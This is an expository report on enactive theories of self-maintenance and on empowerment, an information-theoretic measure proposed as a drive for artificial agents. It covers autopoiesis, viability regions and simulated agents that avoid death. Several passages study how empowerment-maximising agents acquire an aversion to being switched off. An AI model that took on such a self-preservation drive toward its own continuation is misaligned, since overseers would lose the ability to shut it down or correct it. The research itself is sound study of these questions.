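# Empowerment and the Free-Energy Principle as Formal Accounts of Self-Maintenance and Viability

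## What self-maintenance means in the enactive tradition

Empowerment and the free-energy principle are two mathematical frameworks proposed as accounts of how living things keep themselves in existence. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed the free-energy principle for the brain and then extended it to living systems in general. According to the principle, any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as if it were gathering evidence for a model of itself. Engineers have also built artificial agents around each idea, which raises the practical question of whether a machine with such an objective would try to keep itself running.

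Whether either framework explains self-maintenance depends on what self-maintenance is. The most developed answer comes from the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science and theoretical biology that grew out of work by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the 1970s. It starts from the observation that an organism must act to go on existing, whereas most other durable things, such as stones, last without doing anything. A bacterium's molecules break down and its membrane leaks, and only its own chemistry repairs the damage, so a bacterium that does nothing soon stops being one. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on this point, who held that an organism's identity is something it has to keep doing.

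### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela's name for this kind of organisation was autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, restate the original definition, in a paper that disputes the claim that the free-energy principle already covers it. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components, and it meets two conditions:

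1. Self-production: the components, through their interactions, continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them.
2. Self-distinction: the components make the system a concrete unity in the space where the processes happen, so that the network marks itself off from its surroundings.

A cell is the standard example of self-maintenance. Its metabolism makes enzymes, which catalyze the metabolic reactions, and lipids, which form the membrane that keeps the reacting molecules together.

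The definition of autopoiesis is narrower than it looks, as Di Paolo and colleagues show with the example of a crystal. A crystal isn't autopoietic, even though it forms by itself in a supersaturated solution, holds its shape, and lasts. It has self-organisation, integrity and persistence, the properties people tend to use to explain autopoiesis, but once it has formed, nothing in it keeps remaking the processes that made it. Persistence is therefore not evidence of autopoiesis, and an account that explains only why a thing lasts applies to crystals as well as cells.

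Maturana and Varela also distinguished a system's structure from its organisation. The structure is the actual components and relations between them at a given time, while the organisation is the abstract set of relations that makes the system a member of some class. Di Paolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dog called Fido. As Fido grows from a puppy into an old dog, almost everything in his structure changes, but his autopoietic organisation stays the same until he dies.

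Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a kind of homeostat that keeps its own organisation constant, much as a thermostat holds a room's temperature constant. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that organisation is the wrong sort of thing to regulate. A thermostat works because a room can be slightly too cold or much too cold. A system either has the autopoietic organisation or lacks it, and once the organisation is lost, no system remains to restore it. Whatever an organism regulates must therefore belong to its structure, such as its temperature, sugar concentration or membrane tension. Any theory that describes survival as raising or lowering some number is describing structure, and must still explain how that number bears on the organisation.

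### Operational closure and precariousness

Later enactivists wanted a concept that applied beyond chemistry, to nervous systems or habits, and a test for it. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes a test that a scientist could carry out by intervening on a set of processes one at a time and observing what happens to the others. An intervention may only alter another process, as when turning the dial on an air conditioner changes the temperature at which the room settles. It may also stop the other process altogether, as when unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation. Only a dependence of this second kind counts as an enabling relation, and the scientist draws an arrow for each one from the process she disturbed to the process that stopped.

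A group of processes is operationally closed when each process enables at least one other in the group and is enabled by at least one other. In a cell, the membrane enables the metabolic reactions by keeping the catalysts from diffusing away, and the reactions enable the membrane by supplying the parts that repair it. A scientist chooses which processes to observe, and could miss this loop by looking only at the reactions, but whether the processes she observes enable each other is a fact about the cell.

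A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Sunlight enables the network of processes in a plant, but the sun is not part of that network because it does not depend on the plant. The network's edge is also not the same as a physical wall. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that a cell membrane is one of the processes in the network, and so is the CRISPR immune system that single-celled organisms use against viruses. Both help keep the cell distinct, though only the membrane looks like a boundary.

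But closure alone is too weak a condition, because even a system in which nothing happens can meet it. In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that update by a fixed rule, each square in a blank resting state stays at rest because its neighbours are at rest, and they stay at rest because it does. These dependencies form a closed loop. Di Paolo and Thompson rule out such cases by also requiring precariousness, which means that each process in the closed network would run down or stop without the network's support. They apply this strictly, so a reaction that would carry on just as well in the surrounding pond after the cell burst is not precarious, even if the cell had been helping it along.

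A system is autonomous in the enactive sense if it is both closed and precarious. Every part of it tends to fail, and the activity of other parts, which also tend to fail, prevents each failure. Di Paolo and Thompson add that any of these processes would kill the organism if left unchecked. The system needs a constant supply of energy and matter to "buy time" against its own components.

They conclude from this, controversially, that no computer model can fully capture precariousness. A programmer can add a decay term to a simulated cell, but the term itself never decays. They accept the comparison with a model of a river, which isn't wet either, because a model of an autonomous system isn't meant to be one. The conclusion is therefore a minor problem for modelling, but a much bigger one for anyone who hopes that a program could *be* an autonomous system.

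Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility in living things, and illustrate them with the glider, a pattern from the Game of Life. In this cellular automaton, devised by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid is live or dead. At each update, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. The glider consists of five live squares that reappear in the same shape, one square further along the diagonal, every four updates.

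Judging by the names, systemic fragility concerns the whole system, as when a few stray live squares in a glider's path destroy it permanently. Processual fragility concerns the parts, since a single live square from the glider, alone on an empty grid, dies at the next update because it has no live neighbours. Thermodynamic fragility concerns the material that makes up the parts, which in a real organism degrades unless energy flows through it. Beer and Di Paolo argue that these fragilities differ in which aspects of a system are hardwired from the outset and which emerge, since only what emerges can fall apart without upkeep. The glider's shape emerges and can therefore be lost, while the grid and the update rule are hardwired and persist whatever happens to the glider.

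The definitions also give some odd results in toy worlds. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports an earlier analysis in which Beer found that gliders meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions relative to the physics of the game. So do blinkers, which flip back and forth between two positions, and blocks, which are squares of four live cells that never change. Although a block is as motionless as the crystal, the rule recomputes each of its cells from the neighbours at every update, and if one of the four is deleted, the other three restore it. Readers who still find it odd to class a block with a bacterium have a reason to want a criterion beyond autopoiesis.

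### Adaptivity and agency

Di Paolo supplied the missing piece in 2005. Nothing in the definition of autopoiesis implies that a system does anything about trouble in advance. A cell with a tough wall may survive a salty spell without registering it, and a cell with a weak wall may not. That is robustness. Adaptivity is the capacity to regulate one's own states and one's relation to the environment so that, when those states come close enough to the limit of viability:

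1. the system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly;
2. as a result, it turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into the safe kind, or brings them nearer to it, so that later states do not reach the limit while still moving outwards.

An adaptive act takes time and has phases. In Di Paolo's description, the organism senses a negative tendency, activates a response, overturns the tendency and switches the response off. This introduces a gradient. Organisation is all or nothing, but the states of the structure can be nearer to the limit or further from it, and moving towards it or away from it.

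Once an organism is adaptive, things in the world have value for it. Enactivists call this sense-making. A sugar gradient, for example, is good for a bacterium because sugar helps sustain the process that the bacterium consists of. Di Paolo and Thompson support the idea with research on chemotaxis, the swimming of bacteria along chemical gradients. For decades biologists studied chemotaxis as though bacteria followed attractants regardless of how well fed they were. In some species, however, chemicals that resemble food and excite the same sensors do not attract the bacteria if they cannot be metabolised, so the behaviour depends on what the metabolism gets from the chemical.

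Agency is a further step. Most enactive work now builds on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which has three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system defines its own boundary with its environment, rather than having an observer define it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. We usually call a robot an agent because its parts are bolted together and a designer likes what it does, and on this view those reasons are not much better.

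Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the one acting. This is harder to pin down than one would expect. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look almost identical on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for modulation. The states *S* of the agent and *E* of the environment influence each other symmetrically,

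*dS/dt = F(S, E)* and *dE/dt = G(S, E)*,

where both functions depend on a set *Q* of conditions that constrain the coupling. During some interval *T* the agent also changes a subset *p* of those conditions, *Δp = H(S)*, and the environment typically does nothing of the kind in return. The diver's leg muscles change the terms on which body and world interact, from standing on rock to free fall, and after that gravity takes over.

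Normativity means that the modulation can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues run a handful of cases through the three conditions:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | By its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
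| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment according to norms set by its own conditions of viability. Life is sufficient for agency, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not think it is necessary. They allow for agents made of neural patterns, sensorimotor loops or social habits, so long as the processes are precarious and sustain one another. In a footnote, they add a restriction that matters greatly for engineered systems. A subsystem that regulates according to a fixed norm, whatever the current state and organisation of the rest of the agent, acts as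 an external constraint, even if it sits inside the agent's body. A controller with a hard-coded target seems to be a clear example.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, group the definition with the older cybernetic view that agency is robust goal-directedness. They object that persistence and the return to a preferred state are too permissive as criteria, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, though the norms behind that stability have quite different origins. This objection seems right about cybernetics but less fair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions exist largely to exclude thermostats. The two accounts really differ in how much they require of an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson require it to modulate its coupling in the light of possible futures, which is more than compensating for a deviation under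 way. Barandiaran still derives agency from self-maintenance far from equilibrium. His *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces it from protocells to human autonomy, with norms replacing laws and goals replacing equilibria.

### The viability region

Adaptivity presupposes a limit that a system can approach, and mathematics for describing such limits already exists. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby pictured an organism's possible conditions as a space, and its life as a path that absolute physiological limits confine to one bounded region of that space. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) gives this picture a precise form.

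A single state space covers both agent and environment, with an equation of motion *dx/dt = F(x)*. Some of the agent's variables are essential, meaning that they must satisfy constraints, such as a temperature staying between two values. The viability region *V* is the set of states in which all the constraints hold, and its edge *∂V* is the viability boundary. The equation applies inside *V* but is undefined outside it, because the agent no longer exists there.

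Touching the boundary is not yet death. At each boundary point let *n(x)* be the direction that points straight out of the region. The agent dies at the points

*G = { x on ∂V : F(x) · n(x) > 0 }*,

where the state is at the edge and still moving outwards. A state that grazes the edge and turns back survives. When death does occur, the model removes the agent's variables altogether and only the environment carries on. McShaffrey and Beer insist on the difference between dying, which takes time and happens inside the region, and death, which is the moment at its end. They also think it misleading to equate death with the point at which a body reaches thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, since by then the organism is long gone.

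Starting points inside *V* fall into two classes. A starting point is asymptotically viable if the path from it never meets the death condition, and transiently viable if the path meets that condition at some finite time. An organism in a transiently viable state is alive and may look healthy, but it will die unless something intervenes.

Their simplest example is a cell with two kinds of molecule, each of which catalyses the production of the other from its own food source. If *m₁* and *m₂* are the concentrations, then

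*dm₁/dt = 1.12 · m₂³/(64 + m₂³) − 0.05 m₁*
*dm₂/dt = 0.24 · m₁³/(64 + m₁³) − 0.05 m₂*.

The first term in each line is production, which levels off when the catalyst is plentiful, and the second is decay. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if their sum exceeds 20. The viability region is therefore a triangle. It contains one stable equilibrium, near (13.8, 4.7), and one unstable equilibrium, near (4.0, 2.4).

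McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starting points for up to 800 time units each and found four fates within the triangle: survival, death from a shortage of either molecule, and bursting. Every cell that burst was heading for the healthy resting state and would have reached it without the limit of 20 on the two molecules' total. Distance from the boundary is a poor guide to danger. For example, a cell that starts at (5, 13) has a total of 18, slightly below the total of about 18.5 at which a healthy cell stays indefinitely. But the first molecule builds up at about 0.84 per unit of time while the second declines at only 0.49, so the total climbs and, according to the equations, the cell bursts after about six time units.

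A curve separates the starting points that lead to bursting from those that settle. To find it, McShaffrey and Beer look for the point on the bursting line, at about (14.8, 5.2), where the motion runs exactly along the line and then leads back to the resting state. Tracing the motion backwards in time from that point gives the curve, which they call a mortality manifold.

In a further model the cell can move. It lives between two opposing food gradients and always heads for the food that makes whichever molecule it has less of. Where both molecules are scarce, the starting points that lead to each of the two kinds of starvation form alternating bands, which get thinner as they approach the region of survival. Swimming changes the food supply, a parameter of the cell's chemistry that was fixed in the stationary cell. Di Paolo and colleagues maintain that adaptivity requires this kind of change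 to the landscape, because a state on a fatal path stays on it if the laws and parameters are fixed. McShaffrey and Beer instead treat the cell's position as one more variable in a larger fixed landscape. Enactivists doubt that this always works, because they think organisms also change which variables matter.

The bigger gap is that somebody had to choose the numbers 0.1 and 20. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) proposes looking instead for intrinsic viability constraints, which follow from how the system holds together. The glider is again the simplest case. Its viability region is the set of grid configurations that contain the glider, so nobody has to set a threshold; the region ends where the pattern stops existing. The paper proposes working up from there, through smoother cellular automata and simulated protocells, to models of whole cells.

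### Five questions for a formal account

The enactive concepts yield five questions that one can put to any mathematical account of self-maintenance. The two-molecule cell makes a useful trial.

1. Does it explain how the system is produced? In the trial case, partly. The molecules do make each other, but the equations begin with a living cell and have nothing to offer on how one comes about.
2. Does it explain how the system's boundary arises? It does not. The model cell has no membrane, only a ceiling on a sum.
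3. Does it represent the threat of ceasing to exist? It does, and unusually well, since a death deletes the agent's variables from the model. A theory in which the worst outcome is just another state with a low score would do less.
4. Does it grade approaches to that limit? Yes, in the sense that it sorts living states by where they lead. Adaptivity needs something more, a system that can tell these states apart and act on the difference, and the stationary cell cannot.
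5. Does the norm belong to the system or to its designer? Here it belongs to the designers. McShaffrey and Beer could have typed 0.2 and 25, and the cell's chemistry would have run on exactly the same equations.

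## How empowerment is calculated and why it falls to zero at death

The two-molecule cell died at limits set by its designers. Empowerment seems to need no such limits. It depends only on how an agent's actions affect its own sensors, and in the standard models it drops to zero when the agent dies. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, even if nobody has specified what is dangerous. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead that it takes into account, which the designer still has to choose.

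Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*. They wanted to know how animals avoid fatal mistakes. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, and they doubted that natural selection could produce a reaction to every danger, since populations are finite and often small. They suggested that organisms might instead follow a general-purpose guide that works from moment to moment. Nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. In the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player is called mobility, and players with more of it do better on average. The researchers wanted a single quantity underlying all these examples.

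### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

They found it in information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to analyse the sending of messages over noisy lines. Its basic quantity, entropy, is the uncertainty about something before one observes it:

*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the amount by which observing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

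*I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*,

where *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, for someone who has seen *Y*. If *Y* is a perfect copy of *X*, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the whole entropy of *X*. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it is zero.

A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs, possibly with errors, and the probabilities *p(y|x)* of each output given each input describe it completely. How much information gets through also depends on the sender. Someone who transmits the same letter all day conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by assuming the best possible sender:

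*C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)*.

### From channels to agents

An agent can play both parts, sending a signal into the world by acting and receiving it by sensing what happened. Its empowerment in a given state is the capacity of that channel:

*E = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)*,

where *A* is the action and *S′* is what the agent senses afterwards. For a horizon of *n* steps, the input is a whole sequence of *n* actions and the output is the sensor reading at the end:

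*Eₙ = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ)*.

Most work assumes that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance and doesn't revise it. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer, still gives the same formula. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) interpret the formula as combining the diversity of the states an agent can reach with its certainty about which action leads where, so having many options adds little empowerment if their results are random.

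The simplest case is an endless grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put, and always knows its position. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the value for *n* steps as log₂(2*n*² + 2*n* + 1). For two steps that is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 reachable cells, because different sequences can lead to the same cell, as when the agent goes left then up or up then left. An agent that picked all 25 sequences equally often would send only about 3.54 bits, since it would land on some cells more often than others. The maximum in the definition is reached by choosing sequences with probabilities that make all 13 cells equally likely.

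Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed, leaving only the "empty shell" of the body. An agent that seeks empowerment may never follow the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a small world of blocks, loosely modelled on the game Minecraft. One kind of agent could dig but not climb, so any hole it dug would have trapped it. It usually stayed on the surface without digging, yet its empowerment there included all the underground places it could have reached by digging.

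An agent's influence counts toward its empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. On the grid, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Adding a box that the agent can push but not sense leaves this value unchanged. If the agent also has a sensor for the box's position, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes, even though its possible actions are the same.

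### Computing it and acting on it

If the world is deterministic, nobody has to search for the best sender. Empowerment is then just the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings that the agent can bring about. With noise, researchers usually turn to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, set it out in steps:

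1. Give every action, or every sequence of actions, the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate how far its results differ from the average result over all actions: *d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]*, where *p(s′)* is that average.
3. Multiply each action's probability by *e* to the power *d(a)*, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Actions with distinctive results gain, and actions that duplicate others lose.
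4. Repeat until the average of *d(a)* stops changing. That average is the capacity, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The number of possible action sequences makes empowerment hard to calculate. An agent in the block world has 12 actions, so at a horizon of 15 steps there are about 15 million billion sequences. Salge and colleagues tried 1,000 of them at random and counted the different places where the agent ended up. Any such method also needs a model that predicts the results of actions the agent has not taken, and the agents in the block world had a perfect one.

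To act, the agent considers each action available now, works out which states it may lead to, and averages their empowerment:

*E(a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) · Eₙ(s′)*.

The agent takes the action with the highest average empowerment, then repeats the calculation. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, call this average "expected empowerment". The rule is greedy because the agent makes no plan beyond the next action, but it can produce behaviour that looks planned. In the 2008 paper, the agent controls a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step it can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and it senses only the angle of the pole. From near the upright position, ten pushes can bring the pole to many different angles. The agent was not told to keep the pole up, but it kept the pole balanced when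 it always chose the push leading to the higher ten-step empowerment.

### Why a dead agent scores zero

If all of an agent's actions have the same effect on what it later senses, the sensor reading gives no information about which action it took. The mutual information is then zero however the agent chooses its actions, so its maximum is also zero. Conversely, if two actions led to different probabilities of some reading, the agent could send at least a little information by switching between them. Empowerment is therefore zero exactly when nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it senses at the end of the horizon.

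Empowerment falls to zero at death because the modeller assumes that a dead agent's actions make no difference. In a footnote about adding a predator to a maze, Klyubin and colleagues propose treating an agent that the predator has eaten as one whose actions all have the same effect. Death is then an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. The assumption is reasonable, but empowerment would be above zero if a dead agent could still move something and sense it. Salge and colleagues go further in their introduction and call vanishing empowerment equivalent to death, which in their view gives an agent that maximises empowerment a natural aversion to dying.

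When an agent in a block world touches lava, it dies and its move commands stop working. Every sequence of actions then leaves it in the same place, so its empowerment, the logarithm of the number of places it can reach, is zero. One experiment tested whether agents would avoid this. The agent started in a corner of a small world while lava spread from the opposite corner, advancing every five turns. Most often the agent put down a block and stood on it, above the lava. Some agents dug a cave and sealed the roof, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

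Those results give only limited reassurance. Fifty trials without a death are compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6%. The agent also had an exact model of what every action would do, so it never had to weigh a gain in options against a chance of dying. At first, the lava had little effect on the agent's choices because it was far away and cut off very few places, so the available actions all scored about the same.

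### The floor and the ledge

An example invented for this report shows what happens when an agent can take a gamble. A robot can stand either on an open floor or on a ledge. Its sensors keep a trace of every move, so each sequence of moves leaves a different final reading. On the floor it has four moves, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment per step and 2*n* bits over *n* steps. The total would grow more slowly on the grid, where different routes can lead to the same place. If the robot is switched off, its actions have no effect and it has 0 bits.

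The ledge has more to hold on to and operate, so the robot has 16 moves there, or 4 bits per step. But each step carries a 0.25 chance of a fall, which switches the robot off for good and wipes the trace. If the robot uses all 16 moves equally often, there are 4 bits of uncertainty about its move at each step. After one step, the sensor reading identifies the move three times in four. Otherwise it is simply "off", and all 4 bits of uncertainty remain. On average, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the reading conveys 3 bits about the move. Engineers call such a loss an erasure. Over *n* steps, the reading identifies the sequence of moves only if the robot never falls, so the robot's empowerment on the ledge is 0.75ⁿ × 4*n*.

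| Horizon (steps) | Ledge (bits) | Floor (bits) | Chance of still running on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 5.06 | 6 | 42% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 20 | 6% |

A robot that looks one or two steps ahead prefers the ledge, where on average it falls at the fourth step. With a horizon of three steps or more, it stays on the floor. The risk and the rule for choosing are the same in each case, but the robot loses more from a fall when its horizon is longer. Being off scores zero rather than some large negative number, so a fall takes away only the options the robot would otherwise have had within its horizon.

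So enough extra options can always outweigh a risk of death. With 27 moves on the ledge instead of 16, the ledge would have the higher empowerment at three steps as well. At ten steps it would need about 49 billion moves, which suggests that a long horizon makes an agent very cautious, as long as there is somewhere safe to stand.

### Three agents and too little food

Guckelsberger and Polani simulated three agents that share a limited store of food, which holds at most 12 units. Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and all three start in need. On its turn, an agent either eats, which takes two units and leaves it satisfied, or idles. A satisfied agent that idles falls into need, and an agent in need that idles dies, so each agent must eat at least every second round. The agents cannot see each other. To look ahead, each one starts by assuming either that the other two are greedy and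 eat every round or that they are frugal and eat half the time. It slowly corrects this assumption when its predictions fail.

When food was plentiful, the agents deliberately ran the store down. The store held at most 12 units, so many different action sequences ended with it full, and a fuller store left an agent with fewer distinguishable futures. When there was slightly too little food, agents that expected frugal neighbours ate while the store was full and began to save when it ran low. They started saving earlier the further ahead they looked. So far, this behaviour is consistent with the example of the robot on the ledge.

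Maximising empowerment can fail to keep an agent alive when food is very short. Suppose an agent in need looks one step ahead, the store holds six units of food that won't regrow, and the agent believes its neighbours are greedy. If it eats, it expects them to take the remaining four units. It would then be satisfied, but with the store empty, eating and idling would both lead to need, so its empowerment would be 0 bits. If it idles, it will die, which also gives 0 bits. Because both actions give the same empowerment, it picks one at random, and half the time it starves beside six units of food. Guckelsberger and Polani call such behaviour suicidal.

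Looking further ahead doesn't solve this problem. At the same level of scarcity, an agent that expects greedy neighbours has at most 1 bit of empowerment with a horizon of four and none with a horizon of six. At six, every action sequence seems to end in the same death, so by this measure the agent has no reason to eat now. Agents that expect frugal neighbours keep some empowerment in the same conditions, at most 1.81 bits with a horizon of four and 0.64 bits with a horizon of six.

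Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each, covering 27 levels of scarcity, horizons from one to eight and both starting assumptions about the neighbours. Scarcity runs from 0, where all three agents can eat every round, to 1, where there is no food. Survival over the full eight rounds dropped suddenly at 0.47, where the initial stock is too small to keep all three alive even if each eats as little as possible. The assumption about the neighbours made little difference to the final count, but after four rounds, agents that expected frugal neighbours had survived far more often wherever scarcity was above 0.47. At 0.75, the store starts with 12 units and never regrows, which is exactly enough for three agents to eat twice each. All three were still alive after four rounds even with a horizon of one, so they had wasted no food.

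Guckelsberger and Polani take this as support for empowerment as a general drive, and the agents did ration food without instruction. But they compared empowerment only under different assumptions and horizons, not with another objective. A simple rule of eating only when in need would also have spread 12 units over four rounds, and it would never have left an agent to starve beside food. Their finding about horizons seems more reliable. They conclude that a longer horizon is not always better, and that it should match the time an agent can expect to survive.

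A very long horizon can also fail in a safe world, because the agent can eventually reach every state. Salge and colleagues give the example of a maze with 100 cells. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to move. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

The food model also has the odd consequence that death can count as an option. An agent in need that has enough food for a meal can either eat and be satisfied or idle and die, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at a horizon of one step. A satisfied agent with food also has 1 bit, so the score is the same for an agent one mistake from death and an agent two mistakes away. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent could get back to where it started. This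 would exclude both death and the bottom of the hole.

### Living agents with zero empowerment

An agent can also have zero empowerment while it is alive. The clearest case is the pole on the cart. Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment drops abruptly to zero once the pole tilts past a certain angle, because the push is then too weak to affect where the pole ends up. The agent has lost control only for the length of its horizon. A person whose whole body is paralysed but who can still see and hear would also have zero empowerment, as would a prisoner strapped down so tightly that no movement changes anything. Detecting looser confinement takes a longer horizon, because an agent in a tiny room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field.

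Lack of knowledge alone can reduce the empowerment an agent calculates for itself to zero. On the endless grid, an agent with four reliable moves has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is. If it has no idea, it cannot predict where any move will lead, so it calculates zero, even though its body and surroundings are the same.

Measuring empowerment over longer horizons distinguishes death from sleep, but not from lifelong total paralysis. A patient under anaesthetic for an hour has no empowerment over the next ten minutes but has some over the next day. A patient who is dead or totally paralysed for life has none at any horizon, so an agent that cared only about empowerment would avoid the two states equally. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, accept that zero empowerment does not show whether the agent or its surroundings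 have failed, but they still base an enactive account of death on it.

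## Whether keeping empowerment above zero amounts to self-production

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero does much more than avoid death: it is autopoietic, meaning that it produces itself. They made this argument in a 2016 paper, in response to a challenge that two other researchers had set for artificial intelligence in 2009.

### What Froese and Ziemke asked for

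Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, asked how to build a machine for which things matter from its own standpoint, not just its designer's. Giving it a body and sensors is not enough. One of their examples is a robot with two extra inputs that its designer has labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect the robot's behaviour, but saying that it drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty is a metaphor, since the labels have meaning only for the designer. In their view, a designed "value system" of this kind just makes the link between sensors and motors more complicated.

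They traced the problem to the way organisms exist. A robot is the same system whether it is on or off, whereas a living thing that stops operating stops being a living thing. From this they derived two design principles:

1. Constitutive autonomy: the system must generate its own identity, at some level of description.
2. Adaptivity: the system must be able to regulate its dealings with the world actively, in relation to a viability constraint.

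They use "constitutive autonomy" to mean operational closure (which they, like Guckelsberger and Salge, call "organisational closure") under precarious conditions. It also replaces the value system, because they hold that only a system with a self-generated identity can have goals of its own.

A designer can satisfy the second principle in a weak form by imposing the constraint from outside. Froese and Ziemke discuss a hypothetical robot that must roam a table top without stopping or falling off. Its designer could add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then fail whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing would make no difference to it.

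They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI. It rules out designing the agent directly or evolving one on a computer, because an evolutionary algorithm needs ready-made individuals to select from. The designer may only set up conditions in which an agent forms itself. A few simulated cells met the first principle, but in 2009 nobody had produced an artificial system that met both. Rodrigues Filho and Nogueira (2022), in *Analyzing Enactive AI implementations on Enactive AI terms*, later reviewed the few practical attempts. Almost all satisfied the enactive conditions for agency, but the two design principles proved hard to meet. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, still make the demand, including autonomy among the four enactive concepts they most want AI to adopt.

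### From interaction to a viability boundary

Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as the value function that Froese and Ziemke were missing. A precarious agent needs energy and materials, so it must keep its capacity to change the world and observe the results. Empowerment measures that capacity. An agent with zero empowerment can no longer meet its needs, so Guckelsberger and Salge infer that its organisation will disintegrate and that the agent cannot restore it without help. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the viability boundary and empowerment as a proxy for the agent's internal organisation.

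The proposal has an advantage over watching a single variable such as battery charge. A robot can be off with a full battery, but Guckelsberger and Salge point out that anything that turns it off also reduces its empowerment to zero. Empowerment therefore covers many kinds of failure that a designer might not think to list.

But some self-producing systems barely act. Froese and Ziemke mention *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. It gets its energy and chemicals from surroundings that hardly change and has very little capacity left for interacting or adapting.

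Froese and Ziemke also describe a more extreme case, a mathematical model of a cell by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart. The cell's membrane is made of components called C, which decay and leave holes. A raw material, A, drifts in from outside, and pairs of A combine on the membrane's inner surface to make B. An intact membrane keeps B inside, so B builds up until some of it hits a hole, sticks there and turns into C, which closes the hole. Bourgine and Stewart regard this cell as autopoietic, and Froese and Ziemke agree that it meets their first principle. But Bourgine and Stewart also maintain that it makes no sense to speak of action or sensation in the cell. Without actions there is no channel from actions to sensors, so the cell repairs itself without having any empowerment to maintain.

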